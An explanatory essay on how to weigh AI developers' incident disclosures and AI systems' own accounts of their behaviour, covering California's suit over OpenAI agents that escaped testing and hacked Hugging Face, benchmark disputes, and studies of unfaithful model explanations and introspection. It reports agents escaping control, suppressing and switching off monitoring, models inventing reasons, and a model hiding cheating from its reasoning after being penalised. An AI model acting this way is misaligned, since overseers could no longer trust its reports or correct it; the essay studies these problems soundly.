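A developer can mislead people by stating something false, leaving out part of what happened, waiting months before telling anyone, or describing true facts in a flattering way. A reader needs different evidence to catch each of these. One log entry can be enough to refute a false statement, but a reader can only spot an omission by comparing the developer's account with a fuller one.

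### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise told the public about the human driver but not about the dragging. The clip it showed reporters ended before the dragging. The next day its staff played a longer video for regulators, but a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. California's motor vehicle department said it first heard of the dragging from another agency, while Cruise insisted that it had shown the department the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees already knew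 about the dragging. It blamed poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not conclude that Cruise's leaders had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise paid for the investigation, but the findings were harsh enough that the payment doesn't seem to have influenced them much.

What Cruise told reporters about the human driver was true. But it also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road-safety regulator, which had asked for a full description of the crash. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that the report was false and agreed to pay a \$500,000 fine.

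### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the conduct of its agents, including the July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's Office alleges in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards. According to the office, OpenAI gave assurances that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped.

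NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that after the attack OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important. So if OpenAI did promise constant oversight, the promise was probably inaccurate. Whether it was a lie depends on what the people who made it knew, and "ignored or missed" covers both dishonesty and carelessness. The Florida Attorney General's Office went further in its own suit in June, which attributes OpenAI's success to "a web of deceit" and blames misrepresentations about ChatGPT for shootings and suicides. Proving that a statement was false wouldn't show that it led to anyone's death.

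As part of its allegation of omission, California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng, relaying NBC News, reports that, according to the suit, OpenAI had made only 27 cases public. If both figures refer to the same kind of event, OpenAI published at most a third of the incidents it knew about.

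Developers' incident counts may not cover the same kind of event. "Lost control" could describe an agent that briefly reached a blocked website as well as one that broke into another company. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are cases OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the allegations. A looser definition would give a far higher number. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Probe Tens of Thousands of AI Agent Incidents* (2026) says that in September the two companies were reviewing tens of thousands of cases in which models had reportedly bypassed safeguards or acted without authorisation.

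The press got the figure of 80 from California, which got it from OpenAI, so it is a developer's account passed on by the developer's opponent. California wants to win its case and chose what to quote. But inventing an admission would be foolish, because OpenAI could refute it from its own correspondence, and OpenAI did not dispute the number in the replies that news outlets quoted. OpenAI also had different incentives with investigators and the public. Telling an investigator about every doubtful case protects it from a later charge of concealment, while publishing every doubtful case brings bad press. This could explain much of the gap even if OpenAI did not lie to either.

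Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, quotes OpenAI's response to the suit at length. A spokesperson said the company had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations and set up a framework for disclosing further cases. The spokesperson also complained that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI company has found. NPR's report partly supports this complaint, since Anthropic and Meta have also said that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But similar incidents at other companies don't explain why OpenAI left any of its own unpublished.

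The state also accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) dates from the end of September, about seven weeks before the suit. A limited response after seven weeks could be stonewalling or what lawyers normally advise when a client expects a lawsuit. The correspondence between the state and OpenAI would help to show which it was.

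### Incidents missing from company filings

Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, measured how often 21 companies listed in the United States left AI incidents out of their reports to the securities regulator. They matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database, dated 2019 to 2026, to a listed company that had developed or used the system. They then searched the reports that the company filed in the 12 months after each incident.

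| What the filings contained | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| A description of the incident | 4 |
| A related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 |
| General language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The general language was often very broad, and only 84 of the 278 passages matched both the technology and the harm. If a company's chatbot had invented a criminal record for someone, a warning about the risks of generative AI would have been enough to put the incident in the third row.

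The figure of 4 in 307 is a poor measure of honesty. The database draws on the press, so these incidents were already public. Disclosure rules depend partly on whether a reasonable investor would consider the information important, and Chincholikar and Chawla classed 215 of the 307 incidents as limited in harm. Alphabet alone accounted for 86 incidents and would be unlikely to list every chatbot error in its annual report. The researchers also didn't search company blogs, press releases or earnings calls, and they left out 243 incidents because the companies involved were private.

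Companies mostly disclosed incidents that had affected their financial accounts or led to legal proceedings. Zillow, a property company, reported an impact of about \$304 million, and General Motors reported about \$478 million for Cruise. Companies disclosed something specific about two of the 42 severe incidents and four of the 215 limited ones, but these are too few cases to tell whether severity makes a difference.

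To check their search, the researchers read every relevant filing for 40 of the 300 incidents without a specific disclosure, and found no missed disclosures. A check of that size can't rule out a miss rate of about 7%, which would mean about 21 missed disclosures across the 300 incidents, three times as many as the original search found. Even then, about nine in ten incidents would be absent from the filings. An incident's absence from a company's filings is therefore almost no evidence against an allegation, because companies leave out nearly all the incidents that made the news.

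### Late disclosures

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of this until September.

A delay like this includes the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to tell anyone. California's complaint repeats OpenAI's claim that it found out about the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. If so, OpenAI's monitoring was at fault, and OpenAI could not have disclosed the attack sooner. That is a different problem from noticing an incident and waiting to disclose it. To establish which happened in the Medicare case, an investigator would need to know when somebody at OpenAI first recognised what the agent had done.

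Evidence can also be lost before a developer discloses an incident. If the operator of a government portal deletes its access logs after 90 days, its records of an intrusion on 1 June would be gone by the end of August. A government that heard about the intrusion in September would have to rely on the developer's account of what the agent had looked at, which nobody could check.

Google confirmed an intrusion by its Gemini model only after the press reported it. Google's confirmation leaves little doubt that the intrusion happened, but its timing raises the question of how many incidents developers never disclose because no journalist asks about them.

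With enough cases, researchers could estimate what share of its models' intrusions a company announces. Suppose journalists used their own sources to find ten intrusions by one company's models, and the company had already announced four of them. If journalists were equally likely to find announced and unannounced intrusions, this would suggest that the company announces about 40% of all its models' intrusions, including those that nobody outside has found. In practice, journalists have more reason to pursue a story that the company hasn't told, so this method would make companies look more secretive than they are. A single case like Google's is far too little for an estimate.

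### Two descriptions of the July attack

OpenAI and California largely agree on what happened at Hugging Face but describe it differently. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and "take dangerous actions that no human directed". Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture at OpenAI that puts growth ahead of safety.

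OpenAI attributes almost everything to the agents and seems to present itself as one of those receiving the warning. California says that OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and that anyone should have expected what the agents did. Both accounts could be accurate. Perhaps no human directed the attack, but people built the test environment and decided to use it.

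OpenAI's wording makes the attack seem like news about AI in general, and makes it easier to forget that someone at OpenAI approved the tests. California's wording makes it seem unlikely that careful people could have failed to foresee the attack. A reader can correct for this by asking, for each account, what the other party was doing at the time.

### Anthropic's espionage report

A developer can also make an incident sound more impressive than it was. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The hackers had persuaded Claude that they worked for a security company and were doing legitimate tests. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at only four to six decision points in each campaign.

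Anthropic keeps records of what users ask Claude and what it answers, so its account is good evidence that somebody used Claude for hacking, but weaker evidence of who did it. Outsiders could check very little, because Anthropic didn't name the victims or publish technical traces of the attack, such as network addresses and file fingerprints. Security companies often share these so that others can search their own systems for signs of the same intruder. Anthropic may have been protecting the victims or a continuing investigation, but researchers who suspected the account was a publicity exercise couldn't test that suspicion.

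The figure of 80% to 90% is particularly hard to interpret because a percentage like this means little unless the developer explains what it counted. Suppose the hackers made 20 decisions while Claude carried out 5,000 small steps, such as testing a password. Claude would have done 99.6% of the work by number of actions, but its share could be much smaller if measured by hours of skilled labour saved or by how much each decision mattered.

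Anthropic also corrected its announcement. It first wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second, then changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. The original overstated the speed perhaps a thousandfold. This was probably a slip, though it made the story more dramatic.

Other parts of the account were unflattering to the product. Anthropic reported that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. A company would be unlikely to include such failures in an advertisement, so the attack seems likely to have happened roughly as Anthropic described, though how much of it Claude ran alone remains uncertain.

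### Benchmark scores

Claims about how well a model performs should be easier to check, since outsiders can run many of the same tests, but honest testers can get very different results. For example, in September 2026 OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received scores of both 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of game-like puzzles in which the player has to work out the rules.

The difference came from the harness, the software that passes puzzles to a model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, got the lower score with a standard harness it uses to compare models from different companies. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in its context. ARC Prize published both scores on the same day, so a dishonest tester can't explain the 37-point gap. If OpenAI had published only the higher score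 and ARC Prize only the lower one, many people would have suspected cheating.

The lower score is better for comparing Astra with a rival, while the higher one is more useful to a customer who plans to run Astra with similar software. OpenAI's claim that Astra "saturates" the benchmark fairly describes only the higher score.

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its model o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation that created FrontierMath, tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got about 10%. The gap has several possible explanations. OpenAI may have allowed more computing power or used a different selection of problems, and the model it released was not identical to the one it had tested. Its December chart had also included a lower score close to Epoch's. OpenAI had not made up the higher score,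 but people remembered it without the test conditions.

Which version a developer tests may matter even more. In April 2025 Meta advertised that its Llama 4 Maverick model ranked second on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous chatbot answers. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, as it mentioned in its announcement. When the downloadable version was later ranked, it came 32nd.

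Developers can also test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta tested 27 private variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. Suppose 27 versions are equally good, and chance alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 20 points above its true score. Anyone who repeats the test on that version should expect a lower score, even if the developer reported the original result accurately.

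### Studies paid for by the manufacturer

A few disputed scores don't show how much bias to expect from a developer. Medicine has better data, because manufacturers and independent researchers have both tested drugs and devices for decades. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviews 75 papers that compared the two kinds of study. It was written for Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence.

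Sponsored studies reported favourable results for a treatment's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies did, and their overall conclusions were favourable 1.34 times as often. If 60 out of 100 independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about 80 out of 100 sponsored studies would. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often.

The sponsored studies were about as good as the others on the usual measures of quality, and somewhat better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who received the treatment. A reader who checked only for sloppy methods would therefore have missed the difference in results. A sponsor can influence the result before a trial begins, by choosing a weak competing drug or an unsuitable dose of it, or afterwards, by deciding which studies to publish. Part of the difference may also be innocent,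 because companies have good reason to spend money on trials of drugs they expect to work.

This innocent explanation doesn't work when companies test their drugs against their rivals' drugs. Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) examined such trials of newer antipsychotics in *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*. In nine out of ten sponsored studies, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. Companies often compared the same drugs and reached opposite conclusions, so they can't all have been right. AI developers' comparisons of their own models with competitors' carry a similar risk of bias.

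The exact ratios don't transfer to AI, and drug trials face much stricter rules than a company's blog post does. Still, the ratios are a reason not to be too cynical. In the example with 80 favourable sponsored studies, about 60 would have been favourable without a sponsor, so a manufacturer's favourable study deserves less weight, but it would be wrong to ignore it.

### Admissions and reasons for silence

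Self-interest is a reason to discount only the statements that help the developer. Suppose a developer publishes a reassuring account 95% of the time when its system is behaving well and 60% of the time when it isn't, and otherwise admits to a problem. A reassuring account then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6 in favour of good behaviour (95 ÷ 60), while an admission has a ratio of 8 in favour of a problem (40 ÷ 5). Dismissing everything the developer says would therefore mean ignoring its admissions, which are the most informative evidence it provides.

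In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI had no obvious commercial reason to admit this, but the admission weakens one of the main reasons for trusting developers, which is that they have the best records. If an agent can interfere with the monitoring, the records may have gaps, and an honest developer could give a wrong account without knowing it.

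Even so, a developer's incomplete record is often better than any outside record. NPR reports that California's figure of 80 incidents is higher than the number outside researchers have found. At least some of those incidents are therefore known only because OpenAI recorded them and told the state.

Developers also have legitimate reasons to withhold information. If an agent finds a weakness in someone's website, publishing the details before the owner has fixed it would help attackers. Transcripts may contain customers' private messages or medical details. Anything a company publishes can also be used against it in court, as when Bonta cited OpenAI's October disclosure. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over ChatGPT, according to the Associated Press, so its lawyers had good reason to advise caution. If companies' admissions are used in lawsuits against them,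 other companies may decide to admit less.

But these reasons cover different things. Security can justify hiding how an agent broke into a website until the owner has fixed the flaw, but it rarely justifies hiding the break-in from the owner. Privacy is a reason to remove names from a transcript, but hardly to withhold the number of incidents. Fear of litigation is the least useful explanation to an outsider because it could explain almost any silence. Lawyers would give the same advice to a company that has done nothing wrong as to one that has something to hide.

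### Employees as separate witnesses

A company's official account doesn't show what its employees think. California's complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Their warning is evidence that some insiders are worried, but it is a forecast and doesn't describe any particular failure they saw.

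Current employees can look at recent records and ask colleagues about them. Former employees can usually speak more freely, but their knowledge goes out of date.

NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports on lawsuits that accuse the company's executives over a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, said that incidents like this one expose the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He is well placed to describe how OpenAI handled such threats in 2024, but this remark is an opinion about regulation that someone who had never worked there could hold. An account of a specific warning, with its date and what the team did about it, would be much stronger evidence.

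Silence from employees is harder to interpret. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from raising safety concerns. Earlier, in 2024, the news site Vox revealed that departing OpenAI employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

Suppose 20 employees know about a serious failure, and each has a 5% chance of speaking publicly, independently of the others. The chance that nobody speaks is about 36%, so silence would be modest evidence that there was no such failure. If pressure from the company cut each person's chance to 1%, the chance that nobody speaks would rise to about 82%, and silence would give an outsider almost no evidence about whether the failure had happened.

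## Can an AI system's account of its own behaviour be believed?

An AI system will nearly always answer when users ask about its own behaviour. The answer often reads like testimony, with reasons and regrets. Its value as evidence depends on what information the model had when it wrote the answer.

### How a model answers "why?"

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each one based on what its training makes likely after the text so far. Suppose an agent deletes a folder and the user asks why. The software gives the model the conversation, usually including the commands the agent ran, with the question at the end. The model then continues this text with a plausible answer. If the folder was called "tmp_old", the model may well write that the files looked temporary, even if the name had nothing to do with the deletion.

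The model computed the delete command in its activations, the numbers that pass through the layers of its network, which are not part of the text. Within one conversation, the network can still draw on some activations from earlier steps, but it loses them if the user asks about the command in a new session or the software has replaced the history with a summary. Training also rewards explanations that people find convincing, and people can rarely check whether an explanation matches the computation.

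Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a simple example of an inaccurate account. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, and found that one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, which works but isn't the one it had used.

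The wording of the question also affects the answer. "Why did you ignore my instructions?" assumes that the model ignored them, and people usually respond to that kind of accusation with an apology or a denial. Once the model has written "You're right, I should have", the rest of its answer has to be consistent with that admission. The apologies that users got from Claude in November mostly followed questions of this kind.

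### Grok's explanations and apologies

Journalists have several times quoted Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, as if it were its own spokesman. After X briefly suspended Grok's account in August 2025, Grok gave users several explanations, including a technical fault and punishment for accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. The news agency AFP reported these alongside Musk's reply that the suspension was "just a dumb error" and that Grok didn't know the reason. Musk had an obvious interest in denying censorship, but he was probably right that Grok didn't know, since its explanations conflicted and nothing suggests that it had access to X's records of the decision.

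In late December 2025, Grok produced a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. News outlets then quoted a statement of deep regret from Grok. Ars Technica's *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* (2026) pointed out that Grok wrote the statement because a user had asked for a heartfelt apology. Grok also wrote a defiant non-apology when another user asked for one. Neither text is evidence of what xAI thought about the image, but readers who saw only the first could easily have concluded that the company had accepted responsibility.

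Grok gave a more accurate account of its behaviour in May 2025, when it kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. When some users asked why, it said its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. xAI then confirmed that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to direct its answers on a political topic. Grok was therefore largely right about the cause, probably because it could read the instruction in its context. But it had no way to determine who had written the instruction or why. xAI called the change unauthorised and said it had bypassed the company's review process.

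### Reasons planted by researchers

Researchers can test a model's explanation of its behaviour only if they know the real cause, and one way to know it is to plant it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Albert Einstein appeared in over 99% of the answers. The researchers then edited the written reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer, inserting a reason to omit him. The mild version was that pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name, and the extreme version was "HE IS A HUMAN. I HATE HUMAN."

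Across 50 such lists, the planted reasons reduced the share of answers with the expected item to between 7% and 44%, depending on the model and the reason. The researchers then asked, "Why didn't you mention Einstein?", and counted how often the model gave the planted reason as its own:

| Model | Extreme reason disclosed | Mild reason disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 35.3% |
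| Qwen3-235B | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 14.2% |

When the models didn't disclose the planted reason, they usually made up another. They often claimed to have favoured scientists who did their main work in the 20th century. This excuse is easy to reject because Einstein published his theories of relativity between 1905 and 1915. But a user who asks why an agent skipped one of 40 files may not be able to tell whether the answer is made up.

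DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rates are probably too low. Hao and colleagues seem to have asked the question after every run with a planted reason, even when the item was still on the list and R1 had no omission to explain. The item was still there in 44% of R1's runs with the mild reason. If all its disclosures came from the other 56%, R1 disclosed the mild reason for 63% of its actual omissions. The same correction raises its rate for the extreme reason to only 7%.

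The models rarely mentioned hating humans, which isn't surprising because developers train them not to write such things. But an investigator most needs the reasons that reflect badly on a model, and this experiment suggests that models are least likely to disclose those. Hao and colleagues also found that activation patterns linked to deception and flattery were strong while the models made up their explanations. The same patterns might appear whenever a model writes something invented or agreeable, so they don't show that the models intended to deceive.

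When the researchers put the hint in the user's message instead, the model correctly attributed the omission to the user's request. As with Grok's system prompt, the model could identify a cause that it could read as somebody else's instruction.

### Written reasoning as testimony

Someone who can read a model's written reasoning may not need to ask for an explanation. The model writes the reasoning before the answer, so the reasoning can't be an excuse made up in response to an accusation, and Hao and colleagues' experiment shows that changing the reasoning changes what the model does. But the reasoning may leave out something that influenced the answer.

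Anthropic researchers tested this in 2025 by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had presumably influenced it, so complete reasoning should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1's in 39%. When the researchers trained models in settings where cheating earned rewards, the models learned to cheat but mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

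Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the hint test on 12 open-weight models and found much higher rates of acknowledgement, 70% overall and from 40% to 90% across models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost twice its earlier figure. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the version of R1 he tested may have changed, and that his grader accepted a broader range of acknowledgements.

The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how the reasoning is graded. Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. He also tried a method that searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases to AI judges. For hints about a professor's opinion, Claude Sonnet 4 found acknowledgement in 54% of cases and the other method in 97%. A model can mention the professor and then justify the answer on other grounds, and it is debatable whether this counts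 as disclosing the influence. A single percentage for how honest a model's reasoning is is therefore hard to interpret without the grading rule.

Models also acknowledged some influences in their reasoning less often than others. By the stricter grading, they acknowledged a hint from a leaked answer key 79% of the time, but a hint that they had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation only 36% of the time. An agent that repeats an earlier mistake to stay consistent may therefore not give consistency as the reason.

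In a companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the reasoning with the answer that a user would see. He searched for keywords related to the hint in 10,506 cases where the model had picked the hinted wrong answer:

| Where the keywords appeared | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

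In over half of the cases, a user who saw only the answer would have missed an influence that the reasoning mentioned. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was an extreme case, mentioning the hint in its reasoning 93% of the time but in none of its 819 answers. This is not necessarily concealment, because nobody had asked the models to disclose hints and an answer to a multiple-choice question can be very short. Some of the keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", are also ordinary words that could appear in long reasoning by chance.

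Written reasoning should be more revealing when the model needs it to do the task. A model can follow a hint without mentioning it, but carrying out a complicated plan without notes is harder. This may be changing. According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious. It added that Astra still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

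### Asking a model what it would do

A user who suspects sabotage may also ask the model whether it would ever sabotage anyone, and find a firm "no" reassuring. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such statements predict behaviour in *Strangers to Themselves*. Their nine evaluations covered demographic bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), general ability, cheating to get a high score, misuse, lying under pressure and several kinds of misconduct by agents.

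In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, a user objects to the model's correct answers in many academic subjects. The researchers measured how often the model gave in on each subject, then asked it to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between the predicted and actual rates would mean they rose and fell exactly in step, and 0 would mean they were unrelated.

The study had 12 model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with and without written reasoning. The average correlations with a model's measured behaviour were:

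| Basis of the prediction | Correlation |
| --- | --- |
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model on itself, with its own past results | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst, with the same results | 0.28 |
| The model on itself, with the exact test items | 0.24 |
| The model on AI agents in general, with the same items | 0.28 |
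| Other models on themselves, with the same items (average) | 0.35 |
| How other models actually behaved (average) | 0.53 |

Direct self-report was almost useless, partly because some models denied that they would ever give in. Llama-3.3-70B predicted a rate of 0% on every subject, and Blandfort and Pawar scored such constant predictions as zero. Seeing the test items improved models' predictions, at least as much when they were asked about AI agents in general (0.28) as when they were asked about themselves (0.24). The difference is within the margin of error, so it doesn't show that the general question works better. The similar scores do suggest that models mostly read the items and work out what a typical AI system would do.

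The figure of 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes some of the noise in each, so it doesn't necessarily show that other models predict a model's behaviour better than the model itself does. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's predictions about itself against the behaviour of every model. The correlation was 0.27 with the model's own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the others.

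If all models behaved alike, there would be no self-knowledge to find. They were nearly alike in general ability, where the same subjects were hard for every model and only about 4% of the measurable variation was specific to one model. For agents' compliance with company policies, that share was as high as 97%. Yet in the two evaluations of this type, models that had seen the items predicted their own behaviour with correlations of only 0.11 and 0.22. The models saw only the opening of what could be a long interaction, so the difficulty of the task may explain part of the failure.

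Models consistently gave more favourable answers when asked about "you" than when asked about AI agents in general. In the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they put their own rate 15 percentage points lower when working from a description and nine points lower when given the test items. They rated themselves higher on general ability, where a high rate is flattering. Their direct self-reports also understated measured harmful behaviour, by 42 points in an evaluation of misuse under pressure. Blandfort and Pawar compared the two kinds of question only after seeing the results, so the difference between them is less secure than the findings they had specified in advance.

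Models did better when they had to choose which of two situations was more likely to produce the behaviour, with a correlation of 0.22 even without the test items. This may be because choosing does not require a model to state an incriminating rate. Predictions made with the items also contained a little information that the other models' behaviour could not explain, mainly about bias and sycophancy. That information could come from self-knowledge or from reading the items more carefully.

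The leading models' self-reports were not detectably more accurate than the smaller models', although the data can't rule out a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar think models learn how AI assistants behave from text about AI assistants, and that nothing in their usual training rewards them for tracking their own habits. A model that gives in more often about law than about physics could detect this only by comparing many conversations, but it normally has access to just one.

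The evaluations were public, so some models may have recognised them and behaved unusually well. The study also concerns predictions, and a model might explain a particular past act better than it predicts how often it will act a certain way. Still, "I would never do that" is very weak evidence, because models that would do it often write the same thing.

Blandfort and Pawar mainly asked whether a model knows in which situations it misbehaves. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked whether models that describe themselves as more cautious or talkative than others really are. He gave 25 models from 17 developers 300 questionnaire items about typical AI behaviour, such as refusing harmless requests, and repeated each item 30 times. Separately, he collected 2,500 answers to ordinary prompts. Three AI judges rated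 all of these answers, and 151 people rated a sample.

The models described themselves very consistently, but the average correlation between their descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. The human ratings were imperfect, but accurate self-descriptions would still have produced correlations of 0.55 to 0.78. For caution, the trait that people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less cautious than average, while people rated it as slightly more cautious than average.

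The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40. This may be because preambles and offers of further help are easy to observe and carry little moral weight, so a model is less likely to describe an ideal assistant instead of itself. But with only 25 models, the margin of error includes zero, and self-described verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote.

On one trait, roughly how helpful and adaptable a model is, the self-descriptions agreed much better with the AI judges (0.53) than with people (0.18). A developer who checked a model's self-reports only against another model's ratings might conclude that the self-reports were fairly accurate. The consistency of the self-descriptions doesn't show that they are accurate either, because 30 answers from the same model still come from a single source.

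### Noticing a change inside the network

Some experiments test introspection more directly, by changing a model's internal state and asking whether it detects the change. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. He recorded the activation pattern for a word such as "dust" and added it to the network while Claude answered whether it detected an injected thought. An answer counted as a success only if Claude reported an injection before mentioning the word, and then named the word correctly.

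With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected injections about 20% of the time. In 100 runs without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. In this experiment, such a claim was therefore strong evidence of an injection. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 3%, about the highest consistent with those 100 runs, a claim would be nearly seven times as likely with an injection as without one. A denial was almost no evidence against an injection, because Claude missed most of the real ones.

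Claude did much worse when the question didn't explain what to look for. When asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", Opus 4.1 answered yes 20% of the time without an injection and 42% of the time with one, a likelihood ratio of about 2. Only two of 50 answers suggested any awareness of the injected concept. Users who ask an agent whether something went wrong usually have to ask similarly vague questions.

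Another of Lindsey's experiments tested claims about intention. He put an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude normally called it an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Claude's account of its intentions therefore depends on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. It can also claim, apparently sincerely, an intention that somebody else put there.

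Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injection amounts to introspection. A model might detect that something is odd without detecting that the oddity comes from its own network. To test this, they used prompts to push four open-weight models towards a concept without injecting anything into their activations. The models often reported an injection, even when told to distinguish prompting from injection. Singh and colleagues couldn't run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders have no access to their activations. A model's report that something is odd could still help an investigator, but it wouldn't show the cause.

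Success also depends on what is injected. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), 258 of 500 concepts had detection rates below 32%. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in open-weight models, but they were clearest in the middle layers of the network and weaker in the final ones. A model's answer may therefore understate what its network detects.

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, found an extreme case of this gap. He altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models and asked each whether anything had changed. Their answers distinguished altered runs from unaltered ones 50.07% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. But simple classifiers that read the activations of two of the models were 75% and 96% accurate at telling whether a run had been altered. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but stated less confidence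 in it after an alteration. The eight models had at most 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so their failure doesn't contradict the results with larger models.

### Training models to confess

If the information is in the network but not in the answer, training might help bring it out. Ferrara tested a model given extra training to report this kind of alteration, and it correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs. Blandfort and Pawar had less success with broader self-knowledge. They trained four models on records of their own behaviour, which improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they used to behave.

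Rewarding honesty is also risky, because a model may learn to look honest instead. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

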